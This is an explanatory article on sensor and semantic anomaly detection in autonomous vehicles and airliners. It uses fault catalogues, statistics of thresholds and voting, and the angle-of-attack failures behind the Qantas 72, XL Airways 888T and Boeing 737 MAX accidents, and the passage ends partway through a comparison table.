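# Detecting anomalous sensor inputs in autonomous systems and choosing which anomaly types to detect

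## What a sensor anomaly is and how it differs from an unusual scene

An autonomous system is a machine that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot, a planetary lander or an airliner's autopilot. These systems all rely on sensors. Cameras record light, radar and lidar measure distance from the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses, and other instruments measure position, airspeed, rotation or height above the ground. Software combines these measurements into an estimate of the surroundings and uses it to choose an action. If the estimate is wrong, the action may be wrong too, and there may be no one close enough to the controls to correct it.

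Sensor anomalies and semantic anomalies can both make an autonomous system's estimate of its surroundings wrong. A *sensor anomaly* is a reading that does not represent the world in the way the system assumes, because of a fault, an obstruction, interference or deception. Mud on a camera lens, for example, can cause one. A *semantic anomaly* is a scene that the sensors record correctly but whose content, or combination of contents, is unfamiliar to the system. If a truck carries traffic lights down a motorway, a car's camera may record the lights correctly and the car may still brake for them.

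Engineers guard against both with anomaly detectors, programs that check incoming data and raise an alarm when something is wrong. A *targeted detector* checks for one specific problem, such as a blocked lens. A *general detector* flags any large departure from normal data without identifying the cause. How many of each to build, and which problems to target, depends on what the anomalies are and where they enter the system.

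### From a red light to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. A car approaching a red traffic light goes through all four.

Light from a traffic light's red lamp passes through the air, the camera's protective window, its lens and a mosaic of colour filters, then falls on the image sensor. The camera's image signal processor turns the raw values into a colour picture, and its firmware timestamps the picture and sends it on. A learned model finds the traffic light in the picture and labels it red. The planner applies the rule to stop at red and computes a path that ends at the stop line. Low-level controllers then apply the brakes.

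A sensor anomaly enters this chain before the learned model receives the picture. Mud can cover the window, a stone can crack the lens, pixels can die, the image processor can garble the colours, or the firmware can send an old picture instead of a new one. The car may then drive through the red light even if everything downstream works correctly.

A semantic anomaly causes an error later in the pipeline. For example, the camera image is accurate and a traffic light in it is correctly labeled, but the planner applies the stop rule even though the light doesn't control any traffic.

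### Mud on the lens and traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes real cases in which Tesla's Autopilot software disengaged behind trucks carrying inactive traffic lights, and others in which Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. On one car's screen, a stream of traffic lights appeared to fly through the vehicle. The edge cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also include a vehicle with an advertisement on its rear showing cyclists on a road.

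Elhafsi and colleagues argue that such a failure can't be attributed to a single component. The detector correctly found a traffic light, and a car ought to obey traffic lights. They define a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of observations that are each familiar to the model on their own, in this case trucks and traffic lights. Common training sets also don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore, so even a model that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could report the lights with full confidence.

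To reproduce the effect, the same researchers used the CARLA driving simulator to build 18 scenes with a truck transporting a traffic light and 16 with a stop sign on a billboard or poster. All of these scenes made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The simple planner stopped for any stop sign the detector found, so the experiment shows how the failure works but not how often it would happen in a production car.

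With the muddy camera, a brown patch in the image hides the red light, so the model detects no light. The car has lost information about the world, whereas behind the truck it had all the information and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Why the two hazards call for different defences

A second sensor quickly reveals mud on a camera lens. If the radar returns an echo from a car thirty metres ahead and the camera image contains no car, one of the two is wrong. The same comparison doesn't help when the vehicle is behind a truck carrying traffic lights, because every component is working correctly. Another camera would record the same lights, and a lidar would confirm solid objects at the right distance. Elhafsi and colleagues note that methods that compare camera with lidar monitor only whether individual components are correct.

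Comparing sensors also has limits for detecting sensor anomalies. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of cars' outward-facing sensors, that software for combining sensors often assumes they degrade independently. This assumption holds reasonably well when low sun blinds a camera but the radar still measures range. It fails in a *common-cause failure*, when a single cause makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. For example, one splash from a lorry can coat the camera window, the lidar window and the radar cover. Combining sensors can also mask a faulty one without identifying it, so *isolation*, working out which component is faulty after an anomaly is detected, remains a separate task.

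Software can also check a sensor's measurements against physics. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a parked van, and its lidar scans ten times a second. The van should be 2 metres closer at each scan, so if the last distance was 60 metres, the software predicts 58. If the lidar measures 71 instead, the difference between the measured and predicted values, called the *residual*, is 13 metres, which is more than a parked van can produce.

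The truck and the traffic lights it carries break no physical law. They move at an ordinary speed, and every distance and velocity is possible. A simple speed check would catch the lights, since real traffic lights don't move, but that check relies on knowing what a traffic light is, which has nothing to do with how the sensor works. It would also miss the stop sign on the billboard, which is as still as a real one.

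The two hazards also develop at different speeds. A lens cracks in an instant, while a lidar's laser loses power gradually and vibration slowly shifts a camera on its mount. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift especially dangerous because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings diverge. A detector that compares each reading only with the previous one will miss this drift because each change is small. The truck with its lights appears within seconds and is gone once it turns off the road, but unfamiliar content can also build up slowly, as when new kinds of vehicle come into use. Hodge and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to cover several time spans at once, from sudden changes such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse to slow ones such as the growth of plants around a farm robot.

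Sensor anomalies and unusual scenes tend to differ in how many vehicles they affect. Mud usually blocks the camera of one car, but the software that misreads the truck is shared by a whole fleet, so every car running it could make the same mistake when it meets such a truck. The distinction is not strict, because a bug in camera firmware also affects a whole fleet, and a fog bank degrades the cameras of every car inside it. It is useful to determine whether the cause lies in one physical unit, in shared software or in a shared environment, because replacing the camera fixes only a problem in the unit.

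The *fallback*, what the system does after an alarm, matters most for safety. If a camera is muddy, the car can ignore it and rely on the others, wash the lens, slow down, or stop in a safe place. Behind the truck, ignoring the camera would discard a working sensor, and the car should not stop. It should drive on and disregard the lights, but the system can choose that response only if it identifies what is odd about the scene. If the alarm only marked the image as abnormal and triggered the brakes, the result would be the same accident as with no alarm.

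### Fog, glare and night

Many cases fall between a broken sensor and an unusual scene. In these cases, called *performance limitations*, the sensor works but its data are too poor to give the system what it needs.

Fog is the clearest case of conditions outside a working sensor degrading its data. It scatters a lidar's laser light on the way out and again on the way back, which multiplies the strength of an echo from distance *r* by exp(−2σ*r*), where σ measures how much light the fog removes per metre. Meteorologists relate σ to visibility *V* by *V* = 3.912/σ. If visibility is 100 metres, σ is about 0.039 per metre, and an object 50 metres away returns only 2 per cent of the light it would return in clear air. A working lidar can therefore miss an obstacle at half the visibility distance. Possenti and colleagues use these formulas to grade simulated fog, but caution that they do not model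 a real lidar's range.

Rain has a similar effect. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report work in which rain made lidar scans sparser, noisier and dimmer. A learned degradation score rose with the rain's intensity, with a rank correlation of up to 0.82 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This is encouraging for measuring the loss directly, although the test data came from a simulation.

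Glare affects cameras most and has little effect on radar range measurements, so adding a second sensor of another type helps. In fog, the second sensor helps only if it works on a different principle, as radar does. Adding lidar to a camera helps little because fog degrades both.

Night images are harder to classify. If an image is too dark to show a pedestrian, the camera has reached its limit, and the remedy is better headlamps or another sensor. But a model trained only on daytime images may misinterpret a night image even when it shows the pedestrian clearly. The sensor data are then adequate, and the remedy is more training data. The same detector may flag both kinds of image.

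### Five categories of sensor fault

Possenti and colleagues provide the fullest recent catalogue of faults in car cameras, lidar and radar. They sort the faults by root cause and describe the mechanism, the visible symptom and the affected part of the sensor for each. They also supply software with 94 routines for injecting the faults into recorded driving data.

| Category | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
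|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser diode shortens the range of a lidar | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Mud on the protective window creates a blind spot | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a camera relative to the lidar | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | The firmware delivers a picture late | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens lets in moisture, and condensation scatters the light | 3 | 3 | 3 |
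| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

A synergistic fault combines causes from the other categories, and the combination can do more harm than its parts. It may also resemble ordinary clutter in a scene, so a detector designed for single faults can miss it. However, Possenti and colleagues derived the specific pairings in the catalogue by combining single faults, rather than collecting them from failures in service.

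Sorting anomalies by cause helps in choosing a detector. A misaligned camera still produces sharp, plausible images, so the misalignment can be detected only by comparing the camera's output with another sensor's. Detecting late or repeated images requires checking timestamps and frame order. For worn parts and dirty sensor windows, the study recommends health indicators for each sensor and diagnosis that uses data from several sensors.

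The injection toolkit delays camera images by one, two, four or eight frames, a lag of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds. Each delayed image looks normal but shows objects in outdated positions.

For each corrupted frame, the toolkit records the fault, its category, the affected part and, for faults that vary in severity, one of four levels from mild to extreme. These labels make it possible to measure how many faults of each type a detector catches and how quickly. However, nobody has yet calibrated the severity levels against damaged hardware, and the routines imitate the symptoms of faults without simulating the physics behind them. Possenti and colleagues therefore advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity, and testing any detector trained on the synthetic faults on real degraded data before relying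 on it. The toolkit can be used to compare two detectors on the same synthetic mud, but not to estimate how often either will fail on the road.

Such a resource fills a gap, because much of the research on anomaly detection concerns the scene. Bogdoll and colleagues surveyed methods for camera, lidar and radar data in driving, but explicitly left out sensor-layer anomalies, pixel-level anomalies and deliberate attacks. Their survey therefore doesn't cover faults such as a dead pixel or a cracked lens. They followed a scheme that ranks anomalies by how hard they are to detect, from single pixels, through whole domains (such as a change of weather or city), objects and scenes, to scenarios that unfold over time.

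### Two safety standards

The car industry divides these hazards between two international standards according to whether a system has malfunctioned, not whether the problem lies in the sensor or the scene. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines a *fault* as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A fault may lead to an error, which is a discrepancy between a value and the correct value, and the error may lead to a failure, which is the end of the intended behaviour. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the design is not good enough for the conditions.

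Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental faults mainly under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults fall under both standards. In the example of a cracked lens and moisture, ISO 26262 covers the crack and ISO 21448 covers the moisture. Some faults, such as misalignment that comes with age, could be placed under either standard. The study uses "fault" loosely for all five categories, as machine perception researchers commonly do, although fog, for example, is strictly a performance limitation.

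Mud therefore falls under ISO 21448. The truck with the traffic lights seems to as well, since nothing in the car has malfunctioned there either. A safety team that organised its detectors by standard would group them badly, because it would put mud with the truck, although those two anomalies need the most different fallbacks, and separate mud from the cracked lens, which a car might handle identically.

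### Shifts in the data

Machine-learning researchers treat the same problem statistically. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is unlike the data a model learned from. Hodge and colleagues describe the ways the data can change, using *x* for the input (say, a picture) and *y* for its label (say, "stop sign").

In a *covariate shift*, the probability *p*(*x*) of meeting a given input changes, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given that input, stays the same. The York review lists sensor faults among the causes, such as a camera that produces blurred pictures. It also lists unexpected amounts of rain or fog, using a model at night after training it on daytime data, and importing a car built for American roads to Britain.

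A *semantic shift* changes the labels. It may be a *label shift*, in which *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x*|*y*) stays the same. The review's example is the arrival of a new class, such as a newly introduced road sign. It may instead be a *concept shift*, in which the inputs stay the same and *p*(*y*|*x*) changes because people have redefined a label. Hodge and colleagues conclude that run-time monitoring should have several parts, because a system may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never encountered.

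Sensor anomalies and semantic anomalies correspond only roughly to covariate shift and semantic shift. A camera that freezes and keeps sending its last good picture produces a sensor anomaly, but that picture is typical of the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar pictures won't flag it. The fault is that the picture no longer updates as the road changes, so it may show an empty road when the real one is not. The truck fits semantic shift poorly because it involves no new class of object and no redefined label, only two familiar things in an unfamiliar relation. The York review counts a changed camera angle among the causes of semantic shift, because objects then appear in orientations the designers did not foresee, but an engineer would call a camera that had slipped on its mount a calibration fault.

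Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on whether it is compared with the system's intended operating conditions or with what the model has learned. Engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and then train a model that covers most of it. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from the few pictures available. Both signs are out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model, but only the Chinese sign means that the car has left the conditions in which its makers claimed it was safe.

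### Thresholds, false alarms and missed detections

A detector usually produces a score, and its designers choose a *threshold*, the score above which it raises an alarm. An alarm when there is no anomaly is a *false alarm*. An anomaly that raises no alarm, or raises one too late to act on, is a *missed detection*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more anomalies. In an invented example, a detector scores each camera picture from 0 to 1 by how much of it appears blocked. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 come from a muddy lens and 9,900 from a clean one. With the threshold at 0.3, the detector misses 10 of the muddy pictures and raises 99 false alarms on shadows and dark tunnels. With the threshold at 0.6, it misses 30 muddy pictures and raises 10 false alarms.

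At the lower threshold, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent (99 out of 9,900). Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers write requirements in this form, with a given false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than simply asking for "a robust OOD detector". A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can still mislead, because more than half of the 189 alarms in the example are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 pictures were muddy, the same detector would catch nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly eleven in twelve alarms would be wrong. Serious anomalies are rare, so a detector that performs well in a test where half the pictures are bad may raise mostly false alarms in service.

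Designers can suppress some false alarms by requiring the detector's score to exceed its threshold on, for example, five consecutive images, so that a stray shadow in one image doesn't trigger an alarm. At ten images per second, this delays an alarm by up to half a second, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels ten metres. It also doesn't prevent false alarms from unusual scenes that last longer than five images, such as a tunnel. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the fallback that an alarm triggers. A low threshold is acceptable if an alarm only starts the lens washer, because a false alarm wastes just a little water. If an alarm stops the car on a motorway, the threshold has to be much higher, or another sensor has to confirm the anomaly before the car brakes.

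## Angle-of-attack sensors on three airliners

Airliners check their sensors with the same comparisons, thresholds and delays as a car's camera monitor, but the signal is much simpler. An angle of attack is a single number, so the rule that accepts or rejects it is short enough to follow step by step. Accident investigators have also published faulty readings that the rule accepted.

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the line from an aircraft's tail to its nose and the oncoming air. An aircraft in level flight with its nose 3 degrees above the horizon has an angle of attack of 3 degrees. If it keeps its nose there but sinks along a path 4 degrees below the horizon, the air meets it from further below and the angle rises to 7 degrees. A larger angle gives the wings more lift, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing, lift drops and the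 aircraft stalls.

Angle of attack is a more direct guide than speed to how close an aircraft is to stalling, because a heavy or steeply turning aircraft stalls at a higher speed than a light one flying straight. Designers therefore let flight computers push the nose down when the angle gets too large. If the sensor reads too high, the computer may push an aircraft that is flying normally into a dive, and if it reads too low, the computer may do nothing as the aircraft stalls.

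The sensor is usually a small vane on the side of the fuselage that swings to line up with the passing air. Airbus fits its airliners with three. The Boeing 737 MAX has two, and one of its flight control functions originally used only one at a time.

### Qantas 72: a second spike at the wrong moment

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather, when its nose dropped abruptly without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the event in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

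The fault was in one of the three air data inertial reference units, not in the vanes. These units convert raw measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle into labelled numbers and send them to the flight computers. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began mixing brief false values, or *spikes*, with its correct ones. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so the flight computers could receive an unrelated number labelled as an angle of attack. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, but the unit sent spikes of 50.6 degrees and marked them as valid.

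Each flight computer read the three angles 25 times a second and compared each angle with the median of the three. If one angle differed from the median by more than a threshold for longer than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements the computer then used the median. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because vane 1 sits on the left of the fuselage while vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand vanes can give similar wrong values, which would make the median wrong even if the left vane were correct. The computer therefore used the average of angles 1 and 2, one from each side, and limited how quickly that average could change.

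One wild value can shift an average without moving the median. The median of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 is 2.3, but the average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26. Airbus therefore added a hold. If angle 1 or angle 2 strayed too far from the median, the computer ignored both and kept using its last good result for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old angle while manoeuvring. When the hold ended, the computer got a fresh value by averaging angles 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with the third angle or limiting the change.

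The timeline below follows Airbus's simulation of the first dive, with times counted from the start of the first spike.

| Time | Angle from unit 1 | Angle from unit 2 | What the computer does | Angle it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages the two | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Starts the 1.2-second hold and the one-second rejection timer | 2.3° |
| Before 1 s | Back to 2.3° | 2.3° | Does not reject unit 1, because the spike was too short | 2.3° |
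| Just before 1.2 s | 50.6° again | 2.3° | Ignores the new spike, because the hold is still running | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Ends the hold and accepts the current average unchecked | 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Goes on averaging | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Lets the average fall only gradually | Falling towards 2.3° |

The dive required a first spike shorter than one second and another still present when the hold ended. If unit 1 had jumped to 50.6 degrees and stayed there, the computer would have rejected it after one second and switched to vanes 2 and 3.

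At a false angle of 26 degrees, two functions responded together. Stall protection moved the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose) by 4 degrees, and a function that corrects a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain's sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds, partly because the limit on the rate of change, meant to keep out sudden errors, also slowed the removal of the false angle. A second, weaker dive followed at 12:45:08.

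The forces threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Another 39 people needed hospital treatment.

The spikes also set off repeated stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The pilots could not silence them and told the investigators that the warnings were a serious distraction. The same fault therefore caused many false alarms in the cockpit and a missed detection in the flight computers. None of the messages before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls.

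#### Why the backups did not help

The A330 has three primary flight computers, each with two channels that calculate the same commands and compare results. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, which protects against a programming mistake by one team. During the first dive, computer 1's channels disagreed because they sampled the angles at slightly different moments, and the computer lost control of the elevators. Computer 2 took over, applied the same rule to the same spikes and commanded the second dive.

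Both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. The extra computers and separately written programs guarded against broken hardware and coding errors, but they all used the same rule. Engineers who count backups can easily overlook this kind of common-cause failure, because no component has broken.

Airbus originally used the smaller A320's rule, which had no hold, on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. On a test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computer rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the rule to prevent this, but the redesign, which introduced the 1.2-second hold, made the aircraft vulnerable to a different anomaly.

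Airbus considered spikes when it assessed the new rule, and concluded that no failure of a single unit could defeat it. Its engineers knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's list of ways the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes, and the unit's built-in tests did not check for them. The ATSB found only three cases of this fault in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit, and could not determine what triggered it.

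This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which the flaw led to a dive. The ATSB judged that rate, about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, acceptable under the certification rules for an event that is hazardous but not catastrophic. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of 1 per billion hours. A single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate, but it shows that a long accident-free record is weak evidence about the safety of a combination of conditions that has not yet occurred.

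#### The repair

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit's air data if a fault message appeared for its inertial part, which measures the aircraft's motion. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the software change that came later. The new rule still averages angles 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold, and it adds more comparisons between the three angles and a check for oscillation. If an angle oscillates, the computer rejects the air data from that angle's unit for the rest of the flight and suppresses the false stall warnings it would cause.

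The oscillation check targets a pattern that the old rule handled badly, in which a value alternates between wrong and right but is never wrong for long enough to trigger a rejection. Qantas had the first version on all its A330s by November 2009. According to the ATSB, incorrect data from any one unit can no longer affect the result. The fix does not cover errors in two units at once.

### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen vanes against a working one

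Airbus's assessment of the A330 had identified one way a false angle of attack could cause a dive, which required two units to be wrong at the same time and by a similar amount. The calculated probability was less than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two vanes failed together on an Airbus A320.

On 27 November 2008, the aircraft took off from Perpignan in France to check its systems. XL Airways Germany was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which the aviation writer James Albright (2016) quotes at length. Three days before the flight, maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the vanes, although the cleaning procedure required covering them. Water got into the casings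 of vanes 1 and 2.

The water froze at about 32,000 feet. Vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 3.8, while vane 3 kept moving. Both stuck values were correct for the cruise, so all three vanes agreed then, and comparing them could not have revealed a problem. The readings diverged only as the aircraft slowed and its true angle of attack increased.

Suppose the true angle of attack had reached 15 degrees. The two frozen vanes would have read 4.2 and 3.8, and vane 3 would have read 15. The median of the three readings is 4.2, and the average of the first two is 4.0. A rule that rejects the outlier would reject vane 3, the only correct one.

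The crew wanted to check the A320's stall protections, which depended on those readings. These protections limit the angle of attack however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Airbus's programme for the check specified 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet, during the approach to land. The captain let the speed fall from 136 knots to 99 (about 183 kilometres per hour) in 35 seconds and waited for the protection to act, but it could not because vanes 1 and 2 were frozen at cruise values.

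The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) take this as evidence that vane 3 was still working. The correct angle was available on board, and it was enough to trigger a warning but not the protections. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had by then moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and together they raised the nose to 57 degrees. The aircraft fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

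The frozen vanes would probably not have caused an accident on an ordinary flight, where nobody deliberately slows the aircraft to the point of stalling. The BEA gave the improvised check as much weight as the ice in its account of the cause, and it also found that the crew had no training for this kind of flight.

#### A clue that did not come from the vanes

One onboard check did detect the problem. It compared two estimates of the aircraft's weight, one from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned and the other from the angle of attack. The two disagreed, so a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew did not notice it.

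The second estimate works because the lift on an aircraft in steady flight equals its weight, and lift depends on the angle of attack and the square of the speed. If the speed falls by 10 per cent while the angle appears to stay the same, the calculated lift falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of its earlier value. The aircraft then seems to have lost 19 per cent of its weight, which is impossible in a few minutes. The difference between the two weights is a residual, as in the example of the lidar and the parked van. It exposed the frozen vanes because ice in a vane does not affect fuel or take-off weight. But the pilots saw only a message to check a weight, and would have had to work out that the cause was a sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

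The same arithmetic accounts for another finding. The speed scale in front of the pilots marks the speeds at which the protections should act. With angle α and speed *V*, the speed at which the aircraft would reach a limiting angle is roughly

*V*(limit) = *V* × √(*C*(α) / *C*(α limit)),

where *C* is the lift that the wing produces at a given angle for a fixed speed. If α is frozen, the square root is constant. Say it is 0.8. At 150 knots the scale then puts the limit at 120, and when the aircraft has slowed to 120, the limit has moved down to 96. The aircraft never reaches it. The BEA found the same pattern on the flight, in which the displayed limits were too low and proportional to the airspeed. The pilots had no easy way to notice, since the BEA's report also states that angle of attack is not a parameter by which pilots fly.

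### What voting can and cannot do

After 2008, vanes on the same aircraft continued to freeze at the same time. An emergency directive from the European aviation regulator, EASA (2012), describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb. The suspected cause was a type of conical mounting plate fitted to the sensors. The danger in this case was a dive. The protection acts at a smaller angle at higher speeds, so the reading from a vane frozen at a normal climbing angle can exceed the limit as the aircraft accelerates, and the computer then pushes the nose down.

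The same thing happened to an A321 in 2014. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that two vanes had frozen and that the flight computer rejected data from the third, unfrozen vane because it differed from the other two. The pilots had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back to stay level until they disabled the protection by switching off a second unit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ordered airlines to replace certain sensors across the A320 family, citing two blocked probes on an A321.

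A short calculation explains why these events are so much more common than a count of sensors would lead one to expect. Suppose that each of three sensors has a probability *p* = 0.0001 of failing in a given hour, that every hour starts with all three working, that a failed sensor sends a false value, and that the failures are independent. There are three ways to pick two sensors out of three, so the probability that two fail in the same hour is about

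3*p*² = 3 × 0.0001² = 0.00000003,

or 3 in 100 million. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion and adds almost nothing.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as water or a badly designed mounting plate, that disables all three together. The probability of such a failure is

0.05 × *p* = 0.000005,

or 5 in a million. This is nearly 170 times the figure for independent failures, although each sensor is exactly as reliable as before. The 5 per cent is an assumption for the sake of the example, and nobody should take it for a measured property of real vanes. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With these numbers, the shared cause matters more than independent double failures as soon as it accounts for more than 0.03 per cent of all failures.

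Adding more sensors of the same kind barely changes the probability of a false majority. With five sensors, three must fail to produce one, and the probability of three independent failures is about 10*p*³, or 1 in 100 billion. But the shared cause still disables all five together with a probability of 5 in a million.

Some of the assumptions overstate how well voting works, and others understate it. A shared cause need not affect every sensor, although on the XL Airways flight two out of three were enough to defeat the vote. Failures can also go unnoticed and accumulate. If nobody checks the sensors for ten hours, the probability of two independent failures rises a hundredfold, to 3 in a million, while that of a shared failure rises tenfold, to 50 in a million.

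The calculation also assumes that any two failures defeat the voting rule, but two vanes that fail independently will usually stick at different angles. All three values would then disagree, and the computer could at least detect a fault. Vanes that freeze during the same minutes of the same cruise stick at nearly the same angle, so a shared cause tends to make the faulty values agree, and a voting rule accepts values that agree. Similarly, one forged satellite signal may give every receiver on an aircraft the same false position.

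### Boeing 737 MAX: one vane, then two, then a calculated angle

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser when the angle of attack is high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the fuselage, but on any one flight MCAS used only one of them and did not compare its reading with the other's. If that vane read too high, MCAS could command the nose down, and it could repeat the command after the pilots had countered it.

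This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. The BEA also took part in the Ethiopian Airlines investigation. According to *The BEA Weighs In*, a Fear of Landing article on the agency's comments, the emergency began right after take-off, when the left sensor failed.

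A false angle could not have done this on the A330 near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computer would have rejected the unit before a spike could last that long. The function that supplied the other 6 degrees worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse than what happened to Qantas 72. The harm a false reading can do depends on how much authority designers give the function that uses it, as well as on how well they check the sensor.

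#### Comparing two vanes

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two vanes. If the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not act, and the pilots get an indication that the vanes disagree.

The threshold can't be zero, because working vanes on opposite sides of the aircraft give different readings when it slips sideways. With a threshold of 5.5 degrees, the comparison would catch a spike like those on Qantas 72, where the two sides differed by 48 degrees, but not the frozen vanes of the XL Airways A320, whose readings differed by 0.4 degrees.

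With two vanes, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which vane is faulty, so its only safe response is to stop using both. At the invented failure rate from the voting example, MCAS with one vane receives a false angle about once in 10,000 hours. With two vanes and a comparison, the aircraft loses MCAS about twice in 10,000 hours, because either vane can cause a disagreement, but two independent failures in the same hour occur only once in 100 million hours. This trade-off is worthwhile if the aircraft can fly safely without the function, which is true of MCAS but not of everything that depends on the angle of attack. Shared causes reduce the benefit, as they do with voting. If 5 per cent of failures affect both vanes alike, undetected failures rise to 5 in a million hours.

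#### A third source that is not a vane

EASA accepted the comparison as a condition for returning the MAX to service but pressed Boeing for a further source of angle data. Boeing developed what it calls enhanced angle of attack, a synthetic reading that a computer calculates from other measurements. A third angle makes it possible to isolate a faulty vane. If one vane disagrees with both the other vane and the calculated value, it is probably at fault, and the computer can keep using the other two readings.

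The United States made the change compulsory in December 2022, when Congress waived a deadline that would have required modern cockpit alerts on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the two versions of the MAX that still lacked approval. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports that, in return, Congress required the synthetic angle across the fleet, along with a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings of the kind that had distracted the crew of Qantas 72. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* adds that Boeing has to pay for the work.

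Both deadlines start from the FAA's approval of the MAX 10, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). From one year after approval, no new MAX may receive an airworthiness certificate without the enhancements, and from three years after approval, no MAX may fly without them.

By the middle of 2026 the system was close to service. Boeing's article *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Choi, 2026) states that it had passed all its certification tests and would become standard on new aircraft once the FAA approved the MAX 10, with a retrofit to follow for those already flying. Boeing expected that approval before the end of the year. Its *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that the last planned test flight took place in July, after 976 flights that also covered the enhanced angle-of-attack system. The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August,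 but that approval does not start the countdown to either deadline. Airlines may therefore operate MAX aircraft that rely on two vanes until at least the second half of 2029.

### Running each failure through each rule

Each design seems to handle the failure its engineers had in mind. The table applies the rules to all three failures. The entries follow from the rules, and nobody has tested these combinations on the aircraft.

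| Rule | Short repeated spikes from one unit | Two vanes frozen at nearly the same angle | One vane reading far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane, no comparison | Acts on the spikes | Acts on a frozen value | Acts on the false angle |
| Average of two out of three, with a 1.2-second hold | Can accept a spike when the hold ends | Rejects the correct vane | Rejects the faulty vane after one second |
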